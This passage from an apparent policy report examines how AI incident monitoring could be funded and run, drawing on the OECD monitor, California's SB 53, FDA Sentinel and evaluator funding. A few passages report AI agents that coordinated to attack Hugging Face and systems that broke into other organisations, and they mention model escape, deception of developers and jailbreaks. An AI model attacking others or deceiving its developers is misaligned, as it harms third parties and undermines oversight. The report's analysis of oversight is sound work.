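The OECD's method costs little per article but can produce many false entries. The monitor analyses about 1,000 AI-related events a day and finds about ten incidents or hazards, although the same document elsewhere gives an average of 30. If the models wrongly accepted 1% of the other 990 events, they would add about ten false entries a day, as many as the genuine ones. Classifying the articles separately should catch some mistakes, but the same models do this and may repeat their mistakes.

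The OECD does not independently verify the entries. Reviewing 20 entries a day for 15 minutes each would take five hours a day and cost about $180,000 a year at $100 an hour. That would cover reading the articles carefully but not contacting the people involved.

The monitor may also count the same incident more than once, because it adds articles to an event for only four days. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as separate events. If a newspaper covered the retired man's stroke in March and his family's lawsuit in September, the monitor could count two incidents. The comparison with similar events should prevent some duplicates.

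These differences in method make the totals hard to compare. At ten entries a day, the OECD's monitor would take four months to match the number of incidents the AI Incident Database collected in about seven years. The monitor also counts hazards, and its entries don't have to wait for an editor. Neither total shows how much harm AI is causing, and a rise may reflect better software or more interest from journalists. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD paper, sorts coverage into 14 themes and finds that some take up a growing share, while others decline or fluctuate.

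The overlap between two databases gives a rough idea of how much they miss. Suppose database A has 300 incidents from one year, database B has 400, and 60 appear in both. B has found a fifth of A's incidents, so it has perhaps found a fifth of all incidents, which would make the total about 2,000. In general, if the lists contain *a* and *b* incidents and share *m*, the estimate is

total = *a* × *b* / *m*.

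The two databases together contain 640 different incidents, so they would be missing about 1,360.

The true number is probably higher. The formula assumes that appearing in one list doesn't make an incident more likely to appear in the other, but a famous incident will usually be in both, and one that no journalist covers has almost no chance of being in either. The OECD's *AI Incidents* describes the incidents reported by the media and academics as probably a small subset of the total.

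With more money, editors could fill some of these gaps by searching court records, reading local news in more languages and inviting reports from hospitals. The OECD is developing an open submission process and plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions. Investigating incidents is much more expensive. If each case took three weeks of a specialist's time, at the earlier estimate of $12,000, Open Philanthropy's $100,000 would pay for eight cases. The specialist would still have no right to see the companies' logs.

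When a grant ends, a database can keep its existing entries online more easily than it can add new ones. If it spends $300,000 a year on staff and $30,000 on hosting, a reserve of $150,000 would cover staff for about six months or hosting for five years. A website without editors may still look current, so a user who finds nothing about a new fault could wrongly conclude that nobody had reported one.

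### California's reporting office

California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which also handles earthquakes and wildfires, receives the state's AI incident reports. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat. As in New York, large developers must also submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes the online portal for submitting both the reports and the summaries, which members of the public can also use to report incidents confidentially.

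The reports can be very short. The form has to ask for only four things, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, a legal database:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies
- a "short and plain statement" of what happened
- whether it involved internal use of a model

The office has to do more with each report than the developer does. It must review the reports, protect any secrets in them and summarise them for the legislature and the governor. The public will see little of the reports' contents, because SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law. The office's first summary is not due until 2027, and Johnson (2025) notes that it will be anonymised, so readers won't learn which models were involved.

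General taxation pays for California's office, whereas New York will charge developers for its own. Before California's law passed, the Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025) estimated that the office's work might cost in the low millions of dollars a year, plus a possibly significant sum to set up the system. The governor's budget for 2026–27 proposed only $618,000 a year and two posts, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). In March, the committee's staff recommended delaying a decision on the request.

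The state's Department of Justice, which enforces SB 53, would get $2.2 million and eight posts for lawyers and other enforcement staff. That is more than three times the money the governor planned for the office that reads the reports. Enforcement may well need more people, but prosecutors will have few leads if nobody has time to notice a suspicious report.

California's Office of Emergency Services already runs a much larger reporting system, 911, which is funded by a dedicated monthly charge on phone lines. The state sets the charge by dividing the approved budget by the number of lines. The charge is currently 41 cents per line, and the law caps it at 80 cents. The state could use the same formula for AI. If Californians had ten million paid AI subscriptions, raising $618,000 would require a charge of about six cents a year on each.

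But the 911 charge has not kept costs down. In 2018 the office expected to spend $132 million over five years on a new digital system and finish by 2022. Since 2019 it has spent $456.6 million, and it now expects to finish in 2030. The legislature's budget analysts complained that the project lacked close oversight.

### The incident that didn't have to be reported

SB 53's first major test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's systems attacked Hugging Face. About 1,200 AI agents found a message board that other agents had set up, and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the attack, but a California emergency official said at a hearing in August that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The law also didn't cover incidents disclosed by Anthropic and Meta, in which their systems had broken into other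 organisations.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that California, Illinois and New York define a critical safety incident in the same way. Three of the four categories require actual harm. The fourth, deception of the developer, counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents may have met some of these conditions, but it is much less clear that they met all of them.

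The threshold was partly a compromise. Shortly before the bill passed, amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that actually cause harm, according to the legislature's analysis. Business groups still objected that companies might not know all the facts within 15 days.

Arnold and Llerena point out that the law makes reporting depend on whether an incident involved deception or greater risk, which a developer often can't tell until someone has investigated. They would require reports of unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or security failures, even if nobody has been hurt. They would also let the government demand more detail, such as how the models escaped, which matters more than the date.

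The high threshold keeps the office cheap to run, because developers have little to send it. But if the office received no reports in a year, its two staff could not tell whether the year had been safe or companies had decided that nothing qualified. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

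California and OpenAI both now want stronger rules, and The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes the company's request. In November, the state's recommendations included expanded incident reporting, but the list in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) doesn't include its cost. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, lists how to sort incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages risk for years. A lower reporting threshold would make the sorting more expensive. If developers sent 200 reports a year and each took ten hours to assess, the work would fill more than one of the two proposed posts.

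### Proposals for a wider system

A broader system would take reports of ordinary failures as well as potential catastrophes. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert study that led to SB 53, went further than the law. According to Government Technology, it called for channels for reporting the effects of AI after release.

Lindsey Gailmard, Drew Spence and Daniel Ho argue in Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) that developers and the organisations that use their models should report failures, misuse and unexpected behaviour, much as other industries report accidents and malfunctions. Regulators could then write rules for problems that people actually have, instead of guessing. According to the summary, such a system doesn't necessarily require massive new spending or a new agency, because a government could start small and work with partners. The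 summary doesn't include a cost estimate.

Starting with simple software and a basic form makes sense, but starting with a small staff is riskier because a campaign encouraging the public to report harm can bring in thousands of reports within weeks. If people hear nothing back, many won't report again. A government could instead begin with one subject, such as medical advice, and hire enough people to answer every report about it.

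In 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed three ways to help people report AI flaws before they cause harm. They called for a standard form, legal protection for researchers who follow agreed rules, and a shared centre to pass each report to every company it might affect. At present, someone who finds that the past-tense trick works on five models may have to contact five developers, each with its own form, or may tell only one. With a shared centre, that person could send one report.

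The centre would need to decide who sees a flaw first. The California expert report advises telling the companies that can fix a specific weakness before disclosing it more widely, which is also normal practice in software security. The centre would therefore need confidential storage, up-to-date contacts and someone to chase companies that don't reply. Handling 2,000 reports a year, at three hours each and $100 an hour, would cost about $600,000, close to the sum proposed for California's office. That excludes the far higher cost of reproducing flaws.

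Existing reports could also be more useful at little extra cost. Arnold and Llerena argue that governments should share the information companies report with people who can act on it, since most of the cost is in producing it. They criticise state laws that restrict such sharing. There could also be considerable savings if New York, Illinois and California accepted the same report and one of them investigated on behalf of all three.

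### Company reports and public reports

Company reports usually contain better evidence than reports from the public, because companies can use the logs. But members of the public may notice harm that never appears in the logs, such as the retired man's stroke.

Each public report costs less to read, but more of them arrive. The table compares them for a medium-sized office, using invented numbers of reports and faults.

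| | Company reports | Public reports |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a year | 100 | 10,000 |
| Time to assess each | 10 hours | 20 minutes |
| Total cost at $100 an hour | $100,000 | $333,000 |
| New serious faults found | 20 | 50 |
| Cost per fault found | $5,000 | $6,700 |

The costs per fault are similar here because one public report in 200 reveals something new and serious. If only one in 2,000 did, the office would find five faults at about $67,000 each. The table leaves out what companies spend preparing their reports, which could easily exceed what the office spends reading them.

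Reading everything would take about 4,300 hours a year. California's two proposed staff could work about 3,600 hours between them, so they would fall behind on the reading alone. Investigating each of the 70 faults for three weeks would add $840,000, bringing the total to nearly $1.3 million. That is about twice the governor's proposal and closer to the legislature's original estimate.

Arnold and Llerena suggest several ways to make reporting less burdensome for companies. A company dealing with an emergency could send a short notice first and the details later. Companies could report less urgent incidents periodically, combining and anonymising some of them so that developers who look hard for incidents don't suffer for it.

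For public reports, the largest saving would come from using software to group similar ones, as the OECD's monitor does with news, and having a person read a few from each group. Repeated reports also help show what to investigate. One complaint that an app told someone to stop taking a blood thinner may be a misunderstanding, but eight complaints about the same app in a fortnight are a good reason to investigate. The office should still read a random sample of the reports that don't fit any group, because the first report of a new fault will be among them.

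The two kinds of report work better together. The daughter's message could prompt the office to ask the app firm for its logs and check whether other users had received the same advice. The office would need legal power to request records about harms well below California's current threshold.

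## Public monitoring systems and government budgets

A government can collect reports of harm, which depends on someone noticing the harm and writing in, but it can also search for harm itself. The FDA does both for medicines. It has collected reports of suspected reactions for decades, and since 2016 it has run Sentinel, a system that searches health records, at full scale. Taxpayers help pay for both, so drug safety is a useful example of what public money can buy and how secure that money is.

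### Passive reporting and the reactions it misses

Doctors and patients can tell the FDA about a suspected drug reaction, but they don't have to. Drug companies must pass on what they hear, within 15 days if a reaction is serious and not already on the label. FDA staff then look for reactions that come up unusually often with one drug. A simple version of the calculation compares the share of a drug's reports that mention a reaction with the share for all other drugs:

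ratio = (*a* / *n*) / (*c* / *m*).

The ratio is the share of a drug's reports that mention the reaction, divided by the same share for all other drugs. If 50 of 1,000 reports about a new drug (5%) mention liver failure, compared with 1% of reports about other drugs, the ratio is 5 and someone should read those 50 reports.

The main weakness is that most drug reactions never reach the regulator. In 2006 Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that estimated what share of known reactions went unreported. *Why are there deadly drugs?* gives the median as 94%, and *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms* reports that the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%.

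Doctors miss or ignore serious reactions too. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening condition in which the skin peels away in sheets. Only 4% of the cases reached the national reporting programme. One Australian centre had reports for 72% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions. But in a group of 80 patients with anaphylaxis, a dangerous allergic reaction, fewer than half had a report.

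Missing reports distort the ratio because doctors don't report every kind of reaction equally often. They are more likely to report one that surprises them. Suppose a painkiller causes 1,000 heart attacks and 1,000 severe rashes, and doctors report 1% of the heart attacks and 20% of the rashes. The FDA then receives 10 reports of heart attacks and 200 of rashes, and may worry about the wrong problem. The reports also don't show how many people took the drug, so the FDA can't use them to work out the risk of either reaction.

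### How Sentinel searches records it doesn't hold

Insurers already know who filled a prescription and who later went to hospital, whether or not a doctor suspected the drug. Sentinel uses these records in five steps:

1. Insurers and other "data partners" convert their records into a common format, so that a stroke looks the same in every database.
2. The FDA and a contractor, the Sentinel Operations Center, design a study and write one program for it.
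3. Each partner runs the program on its own records, behind its own firewall.
4. The partner sends back summary results that don't identify patients.
5. The Operations Center combines the results for the FDA.

FDA's *Update on Facilitation of Public and Sponsor Access* explains that the agency has no direct access to the partners' records and keeps no copy of them.

Suppose the FDA wants to know whether patients on a new blood thinner have more strokes than patients on an older one. Three insurers might return these invented figures:

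| Insurer | Patients on new drug | Strokes | Patients on old drug | Strokes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40,000 | 120 | 60,000 | 120 |
| B | 25,000 | 70 | 30,000 | 55 |
| C | 10,000 | 35 | 20,000 | 45 |
| Total | 75,000 | 225 | 110,000 | 220 |

Strokes affected 0.3% of patients on the new drug and 0.2% on the old one, a ratio of 1.5 (95% confidence interval about 1.25 to 1.8). Insurer C alone would have found a similar ratio, but with an interval from about 1.0 (no difference) to 2.4. A real study would also adjust for age and previous illness, since doctors may give the new drug to sicker patients.

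As of April 2024, the partners had 128.7 million people enrolled, according to Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025). The database held 371 million patient identifiers in all, more than the population of the United States, presumably because some people get a new identifier when they change insurers.

Ustekinumab, sold as Stelara, treats Crohn's disease, a bowel condition, by suppressing part of the immune system, so it can lead to serious infections. The FDA decided that it could study this risk through Sentinel instead of ordering the manufacturer to do so. Based on the results, the agency concluded that the existing warning was adequate for Crohn's patients and took no further action. A separate study of patients with ulcerative colitis was still under way at the end of 2024.

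Passive reports remain useful because they suggest what to look for. In one case, a published report described a baby whose blood sugar fell dangerously during treatment with nadolol, a beta-blocker. The FDA used Sentinel to examine how doctors prescribed beta-blockers to children and how often low blood sugar followed. It then approved new wording about the risk on beta-blocker labels, based partly on that evidence.

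Searching without a specific question has produced less. The FDA now runs routine searches for unexpected reactions to widely used new drugs. By the end of 2024, these searches had raised two alerts that led to an investigation, and the FDA closed both at an early stage. Sentinel's insurance claims also leave out many clinical details, so the agency sometimes decides that the data are inadequate for a question and orders the company to do a study instead.

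Between 2022 and 2024, the FDA pursued 86 Sentinel studies. The work contributed to four label changes and one product withdrawal, and in 17 studies the agency concluded that no action was needed. The Sentinel Operations Center prepared these figures with the FDA, so they are a fair account of activity but not an independent measure of how many people the system protected.

### What Sentinel costs and who pays

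The public figures for the FDA's Sentinel are mostly contract ceilings, which can be well above actual spending. The pilot began with a four-year contract worth $72 million (Pink Sheet, *"Mini Sentinel" With Harvard Gets FDA Halfway To Health Record Target*). The pilot's funding cap later rose from $100 million to $135 million (Medtech Insight, *Cap On Mini-Sentinel Funds Raised To $135 Mil*). In 2019 the FDA planned contracts of up to $220 million for three new centres (Citeline, *US FDA's Sentinel To Begin Expansion This Fall*).

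The most recent contract gives a better idea of running costs. HigherGov's *Sentinel 2.0 Bridge Contract* (2026), which reproduces the federal record, puts the contract's value at up to $31.7 million over 18 months from March 2026. That is about $21 million a year, or 16 cents for each person enrolled. The FDA initially committed only $10.5 million, for the first six months. It awarded the contract without competition because it believed only Harvard Pilgrim Health Care could do the work, which leaves the agency little room to bargain over the price.

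FDA's *Financial Report to Congress* breaks down the $10 million in drug-company fees that went to Sentinel in fiscal year 2025: $4.5 million for developing and managing the system, $2.4 million for safety analyses, $1.5 million for analytical tools, $1.2 million for access to data and $0.3 million for publishing information. Less than a quarter of the fee money went directly to answering safety questions, and most of the rest kept the system ready to answer future ones.

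If the new contract reflects a typical year's costs and all the fee money was spent on this kind of work, fees would cover just under half. The true share is hard to establish. During negotiations over the next fee agreement, drug companies asked for Sentinel's total spending since 2018, divided into fees and taxes. The agency replied that those were historical costs and referred the companies to the ceiling in a forthcoming contract, according to the minutes for 10 December 2025 in FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization* (2025).

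The FDA also plans a new design, "Sentinel 3.0", in which all the data would sit on one central platform and FDA staff would run the analyses, according to the agency's minutes for 20 November. This should make the FDA less dependent on contractors, but it gives up the feature that made it easiest for insurers to take part, which was that they never had to hand over patients' records.

### What a shared query could ask about AI

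Developers, app firms and cloud hosts together hold data that a similar system could use, but the data has large gaps. Some business customers have contracts under which the developer stores nothing, and a model run on a private computer leaves no record that an outsider can search.

A public office could ask companies to record a few details in the same format, such as the date, the type of product and the exact model version. It could then send every company the same question and a classifier to answer it. For the medicine app, the question might be how often the assistant encouraged users to stop taking a blood thinner, before and after the update. Each company would run the classifier on its own logs and return only counts.

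Suppose each of the forty apps has 200 relevant conversations a month, and the share with bad advice rises from 1% to 3%. One app would go from two cases to six, which could easily be chance, but the forty together would go from 80 to 240, which almost certainly isn't. The increase would still be obvious if the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of the good replies, since the measured rate would rise from about 2% to 4%.

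The logs don't show what happened to the user afterward. An insurer has both the prescription and the hospital bill, but the app's record ends when the retired man stops using it. A query could show that he received dangerous advice, but not that he had a stroke. Connecting the two would require matching his conversations with his medical records, and privacy law would be the greatest obstacle at that step.

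Sentinel can legally use some patient data without consent. *Stroke and Bleeding Risks With Non–Vitamin K Oral Anticoagulants* used insurance claims from five data partners without asking patients for consent, because the work was a public health activity and the data were de-identified. An AI office would need similar authority. In the EU, details about a user's health have special legal protection. Deleting names from conversations may not be enough to de-identify them, since people describe their jobs, families and illnesses in their own words.

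Small counts can reveal something about a person. The US agency that runs Medicare doesn't let researchers publish counts between 1 and 10. Under that rule, each app's count of two or six cases would be left out of the results. The companies would need to add their figures together before anyone saw them, which existing cryptographic methods allow.

Conversation counts are also commercially sensitive, because rivals can use them to see how popular a product is. The office could keep each company's figures confidential and publish only the total. But if one model caused a safety problem, a useful warning would have to name it, even if the developer objected.

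The biggest difference from Sentinel is that the AI company holding the records would be searching them for evidence against its own product. The insurers that hold Sentinel's records don't make the drugs, and they save money if they learn that one is putting their members in hospital. The office could check the company's honesty by holding a few hundred test conversations with the app beforehand and seeing whether the company's count included them.

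### Government institutes and what they do after release

Governments have so far put more effort into testing AI models than into monitoring their use. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has a maximum budget of $10 million for fiscal year 2026, the same as Congress set for its predecessor in 2024. At $250,000 a year per employee, including overheads, that would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. The maximum is less than half of what the FDA may spend each year under the Sentinel contract.

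The UK AI Security Institute began in 2023 as a taskforce with an initial £100 million. By 2025 it had a budget of roughly £60 million to £70 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The European Commission's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many of them worked on research funding and promoting AI rather than supervising it.

The agencies' work after release is harder to identify in these figures. CAISI has studied the obstacles to monitoring in the NIST AI 800-4 report, and in September 2025 it published an evaluation of DeepSeek models that were already available to download. That evaluation was testing rather than monitoring of real use, because CAISI chose the prompts and examined the replies. The EU AI Office has the clearest monitoring role of the three, since developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to it.

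The UK institute's work on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 shows the limits of testing. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute's experts needed six hours to find a "universal jailbreak", a way to get round the model's safeguards on a wide range of requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute couldn't properly test the final version before release.

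Another week of testing might have settled whether the fix worked, but it would not have shown how many people later found a different way around the safeguards, or what they did next. To find that out, the institute would need information from OpenAI's logs for as long as the model stayed in use.

In *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, urged the UK government to build its own monitoring and to start immediately with small pilots, including a national public record of AI failures and harms. It warned that commercial interests could determine what the government learned if it relied only on outside providers. A pilot like this needs people who can handle complaints and analyse records more than experts in breaking safeguards, so a government institute's testing budget is weak evidence of its ability to monitor.

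### The case for tax funding

Monitoring protects people who have never bought an AI product, and general taxation is the simplest way to make them contribute. The $60 million office in the levy example would cost about 18 cents a year per US resident. Taxes can also pay for tracking models whose developers have gone out of business or can't be found.

Tax funding lets an office issue warnings for free. The MS-ISAC, which warns US local governments about cyberattacks, lost most of its members after it lost the federal money that had kept it free. Warnings can also stay free when industry covers part of the funding. Drug companies pay for part of Sentinel, and the FDA still publishes the results. Between 2022 and 2024, the FDA posted 221 analyses and 39 packages of code that other researchers can reuse. A rule that requires publication may matter as much as the source of the money.

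Supporters also argue that no company can cut off an office that taxpayers fund. The FDA's recent experience suggests why this advantage over donations and memberships matters. To keep its fee money for Sentinel, the agency has had to negotiate with representatives of the companies whose drugs it monitors. According to the FDA's minutes, the representatives used the talks to ask for more access to Sentinel's data and for quarterly meetings about the system. Those requests may be reasonable, but an agency whose monitoring was fully tax-funded would not have to bargain over them to keep its budget.

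A government can still cut off funding without any company's involvement, as nearly happened to CVE's contract in 2025. Politicians can also affect an office through its leadership. Transformer relayed a report that the US Commerce Department had arranged for Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to direct CAISI, then reversed the decision while he was joining.

### The case against it

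The strongest evidence against relying on taxes is that legislatures often provide too little. The FDA has been building a system like Sentinel for medical devices, at a cost of $8 million a year. It planned to take $5 million from its existing appropriation and asked Congress for another $3 million for 2024. Congress didn't provide the $3 million, so the agency used fees from device makers, FedScoop reported. The FDA planned to expand the system from two devices in the first year to at least 18 in the fifth. The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, noted that even the first stage depended on funding.

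In 2008 the FDA relied mostly on appropriations, but by 2024 fees paid for nearly half its budget, according to a GAO report. Taxpayers kept funding the agency, but its total budget grew over that period and legislators let fees pay for most of the growth. An AI office that starts with tax money could also come to depend on fees, so its founders should decide in advance what any later fees may pay for.

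British governments set departments' spending for several years at a time instead of annually, which makes it easier to hire people and sign long contracts. In the United States, where budgets are annual, an agency can still sometimes respond quickly within an existing contract. For example, the FDA raised the ceiling on Sentinel's contract during the COVID-19 pandemic, according to its minutes for 17 December.

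Governments also struggle to match industry pay. The main US federal pay scale stops just below $200,000, and leading AI companies often pay experienced researchers several times as much. Raising 50 specialists' salaries from $200,000 to $500,000 would cost another $15 million a year, more than CAISI's allowance. Governments can partly address this with special pay rates, as the UK institute has done, or by hiring contractors, as the FDA did for Sentinel. Monitoring also needs pharmacists, statisticians and investigators, who usually earn less than AI researchers.

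Taxpayers may pay for work that profitable companies should do themselves. When the FDA used Sentinel to study ustekinumab, it spared the manufacturer the cost of a required study. This had some benefit for the public, because the manufacturer couldn't delay the study, and many required studies have started late or not at all. According to the FDA's minutes for 4 December, industry negotiators expected Sentinel to replace more required studies as it matured.

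If a public monitor searched every AI app for dangerous medical advice, the firms that make the apps might stop checking for it themselves. The legislature could still require firms to monitor their own apps, and could bill them for any public investigation that their monitoring should have made unnecessary.

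## Keeping those who pay from choosing who monitors

Private firms and non-profits also check AI systems, and the developer usually chooses and sometimes pays them. Suppose a law required the medicine-app firm to hire an outside reviewer every year. One reviewer offers to search 10,000 conversations for dangerous advice, which would probably miss a rare fault. Another offers to search 300,000, which would probably include an example of it. Both reviewers know that the firm is free to choose the smaller search.

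### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled home loans into securities and paid an agency to rate them. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes how a bank that didn't get a top rating of AAA from one agency could go to another. Investors relied on the ratings, and the securities collapsed along with the housing market. Moody's, one of the agencies, later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006, according to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's 2011 report.

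Payment was only one cause. The agencies' models also underestimated the chance that house prices would fall across the whole country at once, and an agency with no wish to please anyone could have made the same mistake.

The US Senate voted in 2010 to have a board assign credit rating agencies to certain securities. The final law only ordered a study of the idea, and issuers still choose who rates their securities.

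A checker can also depend on the company it checks for other business. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees. Andersen overlooked signs of fraud, and Enron collapsed in 2001.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on what happens when companies can't choose who monitors them comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Factories with a high potential for pollution had to choose and pay an outside auditor to measure their emissions each year and report to the state regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a system in which factories didn't choose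 their auditors.

The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. The economists picked 233 at random for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made several changes at once:

- The economists assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, so factories no longer paid them.
- Independent technical staff went back to a random sample of factories and repeated the measurements.
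- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeated ones.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust in chimney smoke). The repeated measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Across all the pollutants, these auditors wrongly reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%, which would bring the rate to roughly 6%.

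Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one. They evidently knew how to take an accurate reading, so lack of skill doesn't explain the false reports.

Factories in the new system also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between factories. The average cut was modest, but most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator. In 2015 Gujarat made random assignment part of its rules.

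The experiment can't fully separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and re-checks, because every factory in the new system got all three together. The accuracy bonus began a year later, which gives a hint about its effect, but by then the auditors also had a year's experience of the new system.

The parts probably reinforce one another. Suppose a firm that reviews AI systems expects $500,000 of future work if it pleases a developer, and someone re-checks one review in five. The penalty for getting caught would have to exceed $2.5 million to make honesty more profitable, which could be more than a small firm is worth. If someone other than the developer assigns the work, the firm gains little by pleasing the developer, so a much smaller penalty is enough. A law that copied only the central pool might therefore achieve much less than the 80%.

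Re-checking would be easier for AI than for factory smoke in one way, because a second reviewer can read exactly the same stored conversations as the first, while the smoke may change between visits. But judging a conversation is harder than comparing a particulate reading with a limit, since two pharmacists may disagree about whether a sentence encouraged someone to stop taking their tablets.

### Who pays AI evaluators in 2026

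METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers could lose control of advanced AI agents, takes no payment for assessing developers' models and safeguards. It relies on donations and a small contract with the EU AI Office, and doesn't accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies or donations those employees direct. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Commitments can cover several years, so this may not be its annual income.

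METR needs a lot of money partly because it competes with developers for staff. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, Barnes explains that recruitment depends on fundraising because pay at AI companies is rising rapidly.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) promotes outside audits of AI developers. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched it in January, according to *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026). By then it had raised $7.5 million towards a target of $13 million, according to AllMind's article of the same title. The full $13 million would cover 14 staff for two years, or about $464,000 per employee per year.

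AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives. But it accepts computing credits from six companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*. METR also uses a significant amount of free computing from developers. Credits are harder to misuse than cash because nobody can pay a salary or a mortgage with them. But an evaluator that plans its work around free computing still loses out if a developer withdraws it. Having six suppliers makes AVERI less dependent on any one.

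Refusing payment means that donors end up subsidising some of the richest companies in the world. In *We are committed to transparency*, FAR.AI, another non-profit, says it charges for consulting to avoid subsidising private companies, and offers discounts to non-profits and public bodies.

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with much the same access as employees. The evaluators' funding varies:

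- METR's donors pay for its work at both companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access.
- Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting firm. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of evaluation.
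- OpenAI signed agreements in November with METR and three other groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. The payment terms for those three are less clear, but Kalkar and colleagues cite OpenAI's earlier outside testing as an example of work that a developer commissions and pays for.

Anthropic's share of the Accenture investment is at least $200 million a year. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding but is paying directly because neither exists yet.

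Accenture has other reasons to stay on good terms with Anthropic. It uses Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, more widely than any other customer, and it earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on the day of the Accenture announcement, calls for evaluators to have no other significant business with the developer. Accenture seems to fail that test. The letter also rules out any payment that depends on the findings, but a developer could still decline to renew a contract.

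### Donors with ties to developers

An evaluator funded by donations can still depend indirectly on the companies it evaluates. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported in March that Anthropic's seven co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. At the company's $380 billion valuation at the time, the pledges were worth about $37.8 billion. The Associated Press put Anthropic's value at roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day on the stock market in November. If the founders still hold the same share of the company, their pledges are now worth around $175 billion.

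Much of this money may go to causes such as malaria prevention. But even 0.1% of it would be about $175 million, more than twice what METR raised in six months.

Holden Karnofsky, who led work on Anthropic's latest safety policy, has acknowledged that the company's employees could become a major source of donations for the kinds of non-profits that might review it. Transformer also reports that he co-founded Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which has funded AVERI and the AI Incident Database, and that he is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. He was once an unpaid adviser to METR, whose page *Holden Karnofsky* discloses his financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its own main funder.

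METR's rules on whose money it accepts have become stricter. In March it told Transformer that it refused money from AI companies, their executives and the people it worked with directly on major risk decisions, though it said it was stricter in practice. It now excludes all employees of frontier AI companies. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, accepts money from large developers. Transformer found no published FAR.AI policy on donations from developers' employees.

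A rule about employees doesn't cover investors. METR receives grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The newsletter article *Who Funds the Watchdogs* identifies Jaan Tallinn, who led an early investment round in Anthropic, as one of that fund's backers and as the main funder of SaferAI, which rates developers' safety practices. SaferAI ranks Anthropic first but has lowered its score three times, so Tallinn's money hasn't prevented SaferAI from criticizing the company.

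Donors can also influence which risks evaluators study. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many of the twelve groups in the AI Evaluator Forum share staff, board members and donors concerned with existential risk. An evaluator could report honestly on the danger of losing control of AI but never check what an app tells people about their medicines. More varied donors would help, but patients' groups and hospitals have far less money to give.

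Relying on a few large donors also makes income unpredictable. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* cites tax filings showing that revenue at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, fell from about $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. The group still spent $2.9 million that year. The filings may exaggerate the drop, because a non-profit can record a grant in one year and spend it over several.

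### How access gives developers influence

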